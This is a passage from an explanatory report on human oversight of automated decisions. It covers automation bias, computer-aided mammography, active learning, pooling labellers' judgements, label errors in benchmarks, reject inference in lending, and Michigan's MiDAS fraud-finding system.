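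How hard the effect is to remove depends on its cause. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people take back an answer they had just given, and most of the extra misses disappeared. People in their simpler task had often seen the target but pressed "no" out of habit. An undo button would help a reviewer who clicks "approve" too quickly, but not one who never looked closely enough to see the error.

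These findings suggest that d falls as a machine improves. Reviews of the field mostly agree. Goddard reports several studies in which people missed more errors when systems were highly but not perfectly reliable, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when they have several tasks and are near the end of a shift. But the 1993 experiment found that accuracy had no effect between 56% and 87.5%, so d probably doesn't fall with every improvement.

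### Wrong advice in clinics

A doctor usually judges one case at a time, more like a loan officer than a pilot, who watches a process. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the research with a focus on health care. Of the 13,821 papers they started with, 74 studies met their criteria. In most of these studies, people did better with a computer's help than without it.

A combined analysis of four experiments measured the effect of bad computer advice. In three of them, some doctors saw only an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, while others also saw a computer's wrong reading of it. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated and handwritten orders for children's drug infusions. People made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the computer's wrong output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The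 pooled estimate was a 26% increase in the risk of error (95% confidence interval 11 to 44%).

Doctors working without the computer got 42% of these difficult cases wrong, so counting every error after bad advice as automation bias would greatly overstate the problem. But their accuracy fell from 58% to 46% when they saw a wrong computer reading, which made them least accurate when the machine needed correcting.

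A cleaner measure is how often people start with the right answer and drop it after consulting the computer. Goddard found four studies that reported this, with rates from 6 to 11% of cases. In one of them, by Friedman and colleagues, a diagnostic program led doctors to the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and away from it in 6%. In another, by Westbrook and colleagues, clinicians' share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50% with an information system, although they abandoned a right answer in 7% of cases. Both tools did more good than harm. But the clinicians in these studies were taking advice, and the gains came mostly from the tools improving their answers rather than from clinicians catching the tools' errors.

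In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in people with a single task, typically diagnosis, when the machine's answer was hard to check. Verifying a machine's ECG reading, for example, means interpreting the ECG again, whereas a gauge can be checked at a glance. This finding challenges the idea that automation bias comes from having too much to do at once. Lyell and Coiera also warn that few studies had compared the bias with a control condition and reported whether the difference was statistically significant.

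### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The largest test of a machine and a person looking for the same thing took place in breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist usually reads the images unaided first, then turns on the marks and checks those areas for anything missed. The radiologist is expected to reject the software's false alarms when deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests.

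The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. By 2002, the public Medicare programme was paying for it, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

#### Reader studies

Early support came from studies in which radiologists read old mammograms with and without the software. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 mammograms from women whom screening had cleared but who developed cancer before their next appointment. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers, compared with 32.2% without it. They also recalled more of the women without cancer, 23.9% compared with 16.9%.

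The trade-off could be much worse in ordinary screening, where a larger share of women are healthy. In the study, radiologists found ten more cancers per hundred women with cancer and raised seven more false alarms per hundred healthy women. About a quarter of the women in the study had cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 in ordinary screening. If the same changes held for 1,000 women in ordinary screening, radiologists would find half a cancer more and recall about 70 more healthy women, or roughly 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The real ratio might be better because the cancers in the study were unusually hard to detect.

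Later reader studies found smaller gains. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, seven specialists in breast imaging found 81.1% of cancers without the system and 84.3% with it, while 13 trainees improved from 75.4% to 78.0%. The trainees gained no more than the specialists, although they had more to learn from the system's marks.

#### Results in practice

Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied ordinary clinics in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), using 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using computer-aided detection during that time. At those seven, sensitivity, the share of cancers radiologists caught, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could easily be chance. Specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared,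 fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The biopsy rate rose by nearly 20%, while the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

Only seven facilities in the study had adopted CAD, and few of their patients had cancer, so the study could have missed a real gain in sensitivity. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, still expected CAD to become increasingly important if designers dealt with some neglected problems.

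Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) had far more data for *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009:

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
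| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Computer-aided detection (CAD) no longer caused extra false alarms, but it still brought no benefit. Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without, and found that they caught significantly fewer cancers with it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of this drop, but the result is hard to reconcile with a substantial benefit from CAD.

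#### Why the gain did not appear

One likely reason is that nearly every mark was wrong. The software in the 19-radiologist study put an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked something in 82% of the women without cancer. It marked the cancer in about half of the women who had one. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, it would make roughly 1,000 marks for every cancer it marked. Radiologists learn to dismiss such marks quickly, and may then dismiss a correct one. If they take the marks seriously, they recall more healthy women.

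Radiologists can also become less careful when the software marks nothing. In that study it left the cancer unmarked in 15 of the 31 cases, which gave radiologists many chances to make omission errors. The evidence for such errors is mixed. Goddard lists four studies in which wrong CAD output made radiologists worse at both finding cancers and clearing healthy women, but other studies found no automation bias. In one of these, by Moberg and colleagues, the software's false alarms were easy to ignore because they looked so different from what usually misleads people.

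The failure was specific to the software of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a large Swedish trial in which newer AI did better. But most US clinics had CAD before anyone had comparable evidence for it.

### Remedies

One way researchers tried to help people catch more errors was to tell them about automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which participants did better after the researchers explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. Goddard's partial explanation is that training seems to work better against commission errors than against omission errors. It's easier to teach people to doubt a message than to look for problems the system hasn't flagged.

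Holding people accountable also had mixed results. In two of the studies that Goddard reviewed, people who had to answer for their decisions were more vigilant and made fewer errors. In a third, by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable had no effect, but pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, made fewer errors. Conscientious people may both feel more responsible and check more carefully, in which case assigning responsibility to careless reviewers won't make them more careful.

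*Check the box!* reports that two-person crews in the simulator were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Two people who look at the same screen can make the same mistake for the same reason. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they catch three-quarters, but if they always miss the same ones, the second person adds nothing. Many European breast-screening programmes instead use independent double reading, in which the second radiologist can reach a judgement without following the first.

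Varying the machine's reliability worked well in the gauge experiment, but it's awkward to ask engineers to make a machine worse on purpose for half of the time. By the figures above, the team with the alternating computer caught about 95% of the faults. A steady computer and a person who catches a third of its misses would together do better than that if the computer alone caught more than about 92%. Above that level, the extra vigilance doesn't make up for the faults the worsened machine misses. Bainbridge's remedy, handing the task back to the person from time to time, avoids making the machine worse.

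Changes to the display look more practical. In one study that Goddard reviewed, people relied on a system more appropriately when it showed an updated confidence level with each piece of advice instead of one overall figure. Another study found that doctors were more likely to follow wrong advice when the program displayed it prominently. Telling pilots the state of the aircraft also seemed safer than telling them what to do, because they still had to work out the response themselves.

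### From the laboratory to daily work

In a simulator, researchers can plant an error and know for certain whether someone caught it, but they have to make errors common to do this in a reasonable time. Even the better of the steady computers in the gauge experiment missed a fault every five minutes, while a pilot may go years without a serious failure. Reader studies have the same problem when a quarter of the cases are cancers. Given what Wolfe and colleagues found, both kinds of study probably make people look more alert than they are at work.

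Other differences may make people better at catching errors at work than in a simulator. A wrong answer in a simulator harms nobody, so participants may check less carefully than they would with a real patient. Doctors at work can also repeat a test, look up the patient's history or ask a colleague. Goddard considered studying real prescribing systems but chose a simulation, partly because studying real systems would disrupt doctors and partly because so little information existed on how often those systems were wrong. Few of the studies she reviewed reported the system's error rate. Without it, nobody can tell whether a reviewer with a given d and f makes a system better or worse.

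Little research examined everyday use, even for a technology as common as CAD. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019) note in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* that many studies had measured its accuracy but researchers had largely overlooked how clinics put it into use.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients that gives an idea of d in ordinary practice. When a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from an ECG, clinicians accepted the mistake in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. The clinicians therefore corrected roughly three-quarters of these errors, much better than the students did with bad advice in the simulator.

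## From the 1990s: human labels and corrections as training data

A clinician's correction of a wrong ECG reading can also help train the next program. This kind of teaching became important when programs began to learn from examples instead of following rules that experts had written.

Such programs need labels, and in the early 1990s people had to supply nearly all of them. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994), David Lewis and William Gale of AT&T Bell Laboratories observed that text is cheap to collect but expensive to label by category. Labelling took less skill than writing rules, but somebody still had to read each example, so researchers looked for ways to reach the same accuracy with fewer labels.

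### Uncertainty sampling

Suppose the bank wants software that picks out complaints from its incoming letters. It has 100,000 old letters and a clerk with time to label 1,000. In active learning, engineers train a first model on a handful of labelled letters and run it on the rest. A selection rule picks the next batch, the clerk labels it, and the engineers retrain the model on everything labelled so far. They repeat this until the clerk's time runs out or the model is accurate enough. They measure its accuracy on other letters that the clerk has labelled. Those letters should be chosen at random, because letters chosen for their difficulty would make the model look worse than it is.

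Random sampling is a poor way to find rare training examples, though. If only 1 letter in 1,000 is a complaint and the clerk labels 500 at random, there is about a 61% chance that none of them is a complaint, in which case a model cannot learn from them what a complaint looks like.

Lewis and Gale's answer was uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples the current model is least sure about. Here are some invented scores:

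| Letter | Model's probability that it is a complaint |
|---|---|
| "You have charged me twice" | 96% |
| "I was surprised by the fee" | 58% |
| "Could someone explain this charge?" | 45% |
| "Thank you for my refund" | 25% |
| "Please send a new card" | 3% |

The rule takes the letters with scores nearest to 50%, half from above and half from below, so that copies of one letter cannot fill the batch. With a batch of two, the clerk gets the letters about the fee and the charge. If she marks both as complaints, the retrained model will probably give higher scores to many other letters that mention fees. Labeling the first letter would have changed the model little, because the model could already classify it with near certainty.

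Chow's rule also sends doubtful cases to a person, but to get those cases right, whereas the aim here is to improve the model for all the letters the clerk will never read. She doesn't have to be very accurate to help. At 50%, the model's guess is no better than a coin toss, so by the break-even condition she improves on it if she is even slightly more likely to change a wrong guess than a right one.

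Lewis and Gale tested the method on the titles of 371,454 Associated Press news stories. The ten categories they used were rare, each covering between about 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 200 titles. They gave the program three examples of a category and had it choose four more titles for labeling in each of 249 rounds. The labels came from the agency's own keywords, so no one had to label titles during the test. The scores below cover four of the categories, and a perfect score is 1. They combine the share of relevant titles the program found with the share of the titles it classified as relevant that were relevant.

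| Category | 999 titles, chosen for uncertainty | 999 titles, chosen as likeliest members | All 319,463 training titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burma | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Bonds | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Quayle | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Tickertalk | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In most cases, the program needed at least 100,000 randomly selected titles to do as well as it did with fewer than 1,000 chosen ones. In some cases, it needed 500 times as many random titles as chosen ones.

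The 500-fold saving partly reflects a weakness in the program. In six of the ten categories, the program did better with 999 titles than with all 319,463. Lewis and Gale took this to mean that it made poor use of large training sets, probably because it kept too many words as clues. The labels were also rough. The keyword rule put an obituary of the ornithologist James Bond in the same category as savings bonds.

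### Active learning against random selection

Selecting examples at random takes no design work and has proved hard to beat. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) compared it with uncertainty sampling on four sets of texts, such as film reviews to sort into positive and negative. Three kinds of model and two amounts of training data made 24 comparisons. Uncertainty sampling did better in 17, tied in one and did worse in six, with differences ranging from 1.9 percentage points worse to 1.8 points better. On a second task, finding the names of people and places in text, it did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

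Those gains are useful if they are reliable, but a bank can't tell before it starts labelling whether its letters will produce a loss like the other six. To find out, it would also have to label a random sample, and so do the labelling it wanted to avoid.

Data selected by one model can also be less useful for training another. When Lowell and colleagues trained a neural network on film reviews selected by an older kind of classifier, it got 65.1% right, compared with 67.2% when it was trained on the same number of randomly chosen reviews. Because labels are expensive, companies tend to keep them longer than any one model, so a randomly chosen set is safer for training later models.

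Later tests also found little or no reliable advantage over random selection. Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, found that one well-established method could be significantly better or significantly worse than random selection on the same dataset, depending on the random numbers used to start the run. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to spot hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They tried four ways of choosing up to 530 comments, with four base models and ten runs each, and none reliably beat random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports little or no gain in a 2026 test of choosing which preference ratings to collect for language models, though it tested only one strategy, on fairly small models.

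Many older claims may also rest on weak comparisons. *The Speed-up Factor* (2026) found that 241 of 306 papers testing selection methods used random selection as a baseline. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, argues that even a random baseline needs several runs, because its reported performance varies by as much as 13% between studies with the same data and settings. The review adds that active learning tends to lose its advantage when the first model has seen very few labels, when batches are large, or when the data change.

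Rarity probably explains much of the difference between 1994 and now. Lewis and Gale's categories were so rare that random selection wasted nearly every label. The film reviews were half positive and half negative, and roughly a fifth of the TikTok comments were hostile after a language model had removed the off-topic ones. A random batch from either dataset therefore contains plenty of examples of both classes.

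Uncertainty sampling also rarely selects examples that the model gets wrong with high confidence. If the letter-sorting model has learned that polite letters are never complaints, it will give a very polite complaint a 2% chance of being one, and the clerk won't see it. Andersen and Maalej describe a different design, called "trick the model", in which people deliberately look for these confident mistakes. The engineers then add examples of that kind to the training data. This is harder than labelling, because people have to guess where the model is weak.

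### Pooling imperfect labellers

The clerk described so far is always right, but real labellers get tired or misunderstand the instructions. An employer who pays strangers a few cents per label cannot assume much about any of them. A common remedy is to ask several people the same question and take the majority answer.

Suppose five people label each letter, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

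10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five people label a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 such people, it is right about 98% of the time. Majority voting improves accuracy only if each person does better than chance. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

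A majority vote also gives careful and careless labellers equal weight. Say Anna is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carol 60% each. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so the bank would do better to ignore Ben and Carol. But the bank has no answer key to check who is careful.

The 1979 paper *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had rated how fit patients were for a general anaesthetic. The method starts with a rough guess at each true answer, such as the majority vote, and uses those guesses to estimate how often each person makes each kind of mistake. It then estimates the true answers again, giving more weight to people with low error rates, and repeats the two steps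 until the estimates stop changing much.

It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without knowing the answers, but agreement carries the information. If two people's mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Anna agrees with Ben on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of letters, and with Carol equally often, while Ben and Carol agree with each other on only 52%. For a yes-or-no question where each person is equally accurate on both answers, write s for 2p − 1, where p is someone's chance of being right. Then for any two people

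s₁s₂ = 2 × (share of letters they agree on) − 1

This gives 0.16 for Anna and Ben, 0.16 for Anna and Carol, and 0.04 for Ben and Carol. Multiply the first two and divide by the third, and Anna's s² is 0.64. So her s is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. (This assumes that all three do better than chance.)

Now suppose Anna calls a letter a complaint and the other two disagree. If complaints and other letters are equally common, the odds that it is a complaint are

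(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

or 4 to 1 in favour of Anna. Dawid and Skene's full method also keeps separate rates for different mistakes, so it can allow for a labeller who sees complaints everywhere.

#### Shared mistakes

Both methods depend on people making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that everyone makes the same mistake on a fifth of the letters, perhaps because they take sarcastic thanks at face value. Each of the five is right 87.5% of the time on the rest, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. Their majority is now right only 79% of the time and can't rise above 80%, however many people the bank hires.

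Dawid and Skene's method can do worse here, because it estimates each labeller's reliability from how often they agree with the others. The five agree on every sarcastic letter, so the method will treat their answer as correct and estimate their accuracy at about 90%. A sixth labeller who understood sarcasm and got every letter right would be rated only about 80% accurate, so the method would give the best labeller's answers the least weight.

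Some mistakes that labellers share come from the question they are asked. Community Jameel's *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?* describes a study of dress codes that compared two ways to get labels. Some labellers judged whether an outfit broke the rules, while others described only its features, and the researchers applied the rules afterwards. Models trained on the descriptions found more violations than models trained on the judgements. Adding labellers who answer the same question wouldn't remove that difference.

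Shared mistakes also do more damage to the trained model. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* distinguishes random errors in labels from systematic ones, such as doctors regularly underdiagnosing one group of patients. Random errors are not all in the same direction, so the model mainly needs more examples to overcome them. But a model can learn a systematic error as if it were a fact about the patients.

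### reCAPTCHA and ImageNet

Two projects in the late 2000s used pooled labels on a scale that clerks could not have matched. One of them, reCAPTCHA, collected labels from website visitors who were typing distorted words to prove they were human. Websites already used this test, but Luis von Ahn and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA: Human-Based Character Recognition via Web Security Measures*, replaced the words with ones from old books and newspapers that scanning software had failed to read.

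Two programs read each page first. If they disagreed about a word, or the word wasn't in a dictionary, the system showed it to a visitor next to a control word whose correct reading was already known. The visitor couldn't tell which word was the control. A correct answer to it counted as evidence that the other answer was careful too, a simpler check than Dawid and Skene's. Each person's answer counted as one vote and each program's guess as half a vote, and the system accepted a reading once it had 2.5 votes.

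In a test on 24,080 words from the archive of *The New York Times*, reCAPTCHA got 99.1% right, compared with 83.5% for standard scanning software. Visitors deciphered more than 440 million words in its first year. Software and people divided the work much as they did at the postal service, and some errors likewise never reached a person. This happened when both programs misread a word as the same real word.

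Software soon read distorted text as well as website visitors did. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2013) reported a network that read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA's distorted text with 99.8% accuracy.

Jia Deng and colleagues paid workers to label the photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted by what each picture shows. *ImageNet: A Large-Scale Hierarchical Image Database* (2009) describes how they gathered candidate pictures from search engines, then showed them to workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site with a definition and asked whether each picture contained the object. More people can recognise a cat than a Burmese cat, so they didn't fix the number of votes. For each category, they had at least ten people vote on a first sample and used the results to work out how much agreement the other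 pictures needed. When they checked 80 categories, an average of 99.7% of the pictures were in the right category.

### Mistakes in the answer key

ImageNet became a standard test for image recognition, so researchers used its labels to score models as well as train them. If a test label is wrong, a model that identifies the picture correctly is scored as wrong.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels seemed unlikely given a trained model's predictions, and crowd workers rechecked them. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels across the ten sets were wrong, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. These are minimums because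 nobody rechecked the examples the algorithm did not flag.

The 6% and Deng and colleagues' 99.7% are based on different samples and different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. A photograph of a dog with a ball belongs in a collection of pictures that contain balls, but it is a bad test item if "ball" is the only answer counted as correct.

Correcting labels could change which model scored best. The image model ResNet-50 normally beats the smaller ResNet-18. With corrected labels, ResNet-18 would come out ahead if the share of originally mislabelled pictures rose by just 6%. Northcutt and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes. A model that copies these mistakes scores higher if the test labels contain them too.

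In their method, the machine picks out a person's likely mistakes and a person decides, which reverses the usual roles in error catching. *Machine learning algorithms for systematic review* describes the same approach with 5,749 research papers that people had sorted into relevant and irrelevant for a review of animal studies. Two people had judged each paper, and a third had settled their disagreements. The reviewers looked again at papers where a model's score clashed with the human decision, and still found mistakes in about 1% of all the papers. Those mistakes matter more because only 13.2% of the papers were relevant. The model improved after the reviewers corrected the labels and retrained it.

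### Labels from language models

People were needed to label training data because machines could not, but for many tasks machines now can. Hakimi and colleagues paid people about 8 cents for each label on the TikTok comments, or $316 for 3,800. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, plus about $6 to filter them beforehand. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did considerably better than those trained on the human labels. Labels from Qwen3.5, a model anyone can download and run, were about as useful as the human ones.

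The language model had an advantage only when the researchers split the task in two, asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively. People had also needed the two questions, because their agreement was poor in a pilot with only one.

People also supplied the standard for judging both kinds of classifier, a set of 1,200 comments each labeled by several people. Hakimi and colleagues used the majority vote as the correct label, checked it with Dawid and Skene's method among others, and had an expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. This supports the standard reasonably well, but where the majority was wrong, a model that labeled the comment correctly would be scored as making an error.

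Some researchers pool labels from language models, as others pool labels from people. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) combined labels from several small models and reported results comparable to human labelling, but warned that language models' labels often fall short of what real applications need. As with people, pooling helps less when the models make the same mistakes, and models that learned from much the same text may well misread the same sarcastic letters.

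### Corrections from users

Once a model is in use, people can keep labeling new data for it by correcting the mistakes they notice. The Library of Congress (2021) planned two ways for volunteers to help with its collections. In one, their labels would train a model, and in the other, they would confirm or reject a model's labels, which would then go back into training. Corrections also keep training data up to date. For example, payslip layouts change, so a model trained to read payslips in 2020 can learn the new layouts from corrected readings of this year's payslips.

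Giving corrections may change how people see the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) had people review a simulated program that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Some only marked its answers right or wrong, while others redrew the boxes. Those who redrew them thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less. All the groups thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. In a second task, where people adjusted which words best showed a text's topic, the extra work had no such effect, and people thought the program was improving when it wasn't.

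A loan officer who spends her day retyping misread incomes is in a similar position to the first group. Lower trust might make her check more carefully or override correct outputs more often.

### Selective labels

The correct income is printed on the payslip, so she can supply it. But nobody can look up whether an applicant will repay a loan, and the bank finds out only if it lends the money. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same gap in bail, where a court must release a defendant to learn whether he returns without committing another offence, and in hiring, where an employer sees only the work of the people it hires. These outcomes are called selective labels because a past decision determined which of them exist, and neither a better labeller nor a language model can supply the missing ones.

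The gap can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender. The company received 390,644 applications and made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default. The other 337,277 applications, about 86% of the total, have no repayment record. LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660, and 180,903 applicants were below that, so a model trained on the loans has no examples of how such people repay.

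The same gap can keep the bank's biased model from improving. It refuses most applicants from the immigrant community, so few of them get a loan and the chance to show that they would repay it. The next model learns from the resulting records, and its refusals look just as sound as before. Testing has the same problem, because the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Without repayment records for refused applicants, the bank can't measure how often the model's refusals are right, so it can't tell whether its officer improves on them.

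Lenders have long tried to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, which they call reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists several methods, such as extrapolating from approved borrowers or giving more weight to those who resemble refused applicants. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues used a form of self-learning, in which a model labels some refused applicants and adds them to the training data. They reported better results than earlier methods on real credit data. But all such methods make assumptions about people whose repayment nobody has observed. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested one such assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

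Another idea is to trust the experts where they all agree. If every officer would refuse a certain kind of applicant, the bank could record those applicants as likely defaulters. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using consistent decisions in this way, but notes that this is risky when it is unclear whether the experts are right. The bank's earlier officers consistently turned the immigrant community away, so this method could label its members as likely defaulters even if they would have repaid.

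### Mistaken overrides as training data

A loan officer who overrides a refusal gives the bank a real outcome to learn from. *Error in the Loop* (Copus, Spackman and Laqueur, 2025) argues that such overrides are valuable even if most are mistakes, and accepts the evidence that most are. For example, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

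Suppose the bank's model would approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and refuse 400. The officer approves 40 of the 400, and 24 of those borrowers default. Most of her overrides were bad lending decisions, but they gave the bank 40 outcomes from a group for which it had none. If 15 of the 40 were self-employed and 13 of those repaid, a model trained on these outcomes may rate self-employed applicants as less risky than the old one did.

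Suppose she instead refuses 40 of the 600 whom the model would approve. The bank now has 560 outcomes instead of 600, and it will never learn whether those 40 refusals were right. Her overrides add data only when she approves someone the model would refuse.

Wrong overrides make bad training data if the bank's engineers record the officer's decision as the correct answer. If they instead record whether the borrower repaid, even a mistaken approval becomes an accurate training example, but they may have to wait years for the outcome.

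Copus and colleagues therefore propose that people should be able to override an algorithm's refusals but not its approvals. They think this is politically realistic because demand for human oversight is strongest when an algorithm denies someone a benefit. They tested the idea on data about parole, credit and law school admissions. In all three, overriding refusals significantly improved the predictive value of the new data. But they simulated the overrides, so the result depends on how closely the simulations resemble the choices of real parole boards, lenders and admissions officers.

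Real officers' choices could be less informative. Our loan officer may approve people who impress her in conversation, which the file doesn't record. If they repay unusually well for that reason, the next model will overestimate how likely other applicants with similar files are to repay. A bank could avoid this without an officer by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. But a random approval may be harder to defend to the public than an officer's second look, especially in parole, where a mistake may lead to another crime.

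Refusals can also be harmful mistakes, though they are harder to see. In a study of parole decisions in New York, Laqueur and Copus estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. There is no record of how people who stay in prison would have behaved outside, so the researchers had to estimate this from the people the board released.

Labelling usually requires the person to know something the model doesn't. But when a loan officer overrides the model's refusal, the result can be useful training data even if the officer is a worse judge than the model, because the information comes from the borrower's repayments.

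## From 2013: public agencies and lawmakers require a human reviewer

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software that could flag someone for fraud, issue the finding and demand the money back before any employee had seen the file and had a chance to correct a mistake. Most of the findings made this way were wrong. After failures like this one, governments required human review by law, assuming that a person would have noticed the mistakes.

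### How Michigan's system accused people

The software was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The agency wanted it to stop improper payments and speed up claims. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency also wanted to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

Claimants reported their income week by week, but MiDAS compared those reports with their average weekly earnings over a whole quarter. Suppose a roofer earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. He truthfully reports no income for those eight weeks. MiDAS spreads the $6,500 over all 13 weeks, so he appears to have hidden $500 a week while claiming.

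*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2018 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the next steps as alleged by people who sued after the agency accused them. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain why he was under suspicion. One question asked whether he had intentionally given false information to get benefits. If he chose an answer that the software treated as an admission, or did not reply within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. He then had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount. If the roofer had received $300 a week for eight weeks, he would owe $12,000 before interest.

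The claimants said that many people never saw the questionnaire. The agency posted it to their online accounts, but MiDAS searched back through six years of claims, so some people had long stopped using those accounts. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and some said they learned of the finding only when the state seized their tax refund. In 2023, however, a federal appeals court found that the agency had sent questionnaires and notices to all four remaining plaintiffs before taking any money from them (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

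Michigan's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings people appealed were upheld, according to Michigan Public (2016). But the agency had little financial reason to doubt the system. Charette reports that the agency's funds grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015.

### What the agency found when it checked

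The agency then went back over its old fraud findings. The Associated Press (2017) reported the results for the first batch, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final ones:

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
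| Computer alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer flag, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure is better known, but the 85% figure covers more cases and is the better one to compare with 44%. If the 40,195 cases include the first batch, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone, so a reversal did not always mean that they owed nothing. The software could not reliably tell an honest mistake from a lie. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and a court later approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

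#### Why the comparison is not an experiment

The difference between the 85% and 44% error rates may not be due to the investigators, because the agency did not choose their cases at random. They may have received cases with stronger evidence, or more cases in which the person had answered the questionnaire.

The table also leaves out everyone whom an investigator cleared, because the agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty. We therefore can't calculate how many errors the investigators caught. Suppose the flags they received were wrong as often as the others, 850 times in every 1,000, and that they never cleared a real fraud. To leave findings that were 44% wrong, they would have had to clear about 732 of the 850 people wrongly accused. The break-even condition's d, the chance of fixing a wrong output, would then be 0.86. But if only 44% of the flags they received were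 wrong, they could have approved every one, with d at zero, and the table would look the same.

#### Why 44% matters

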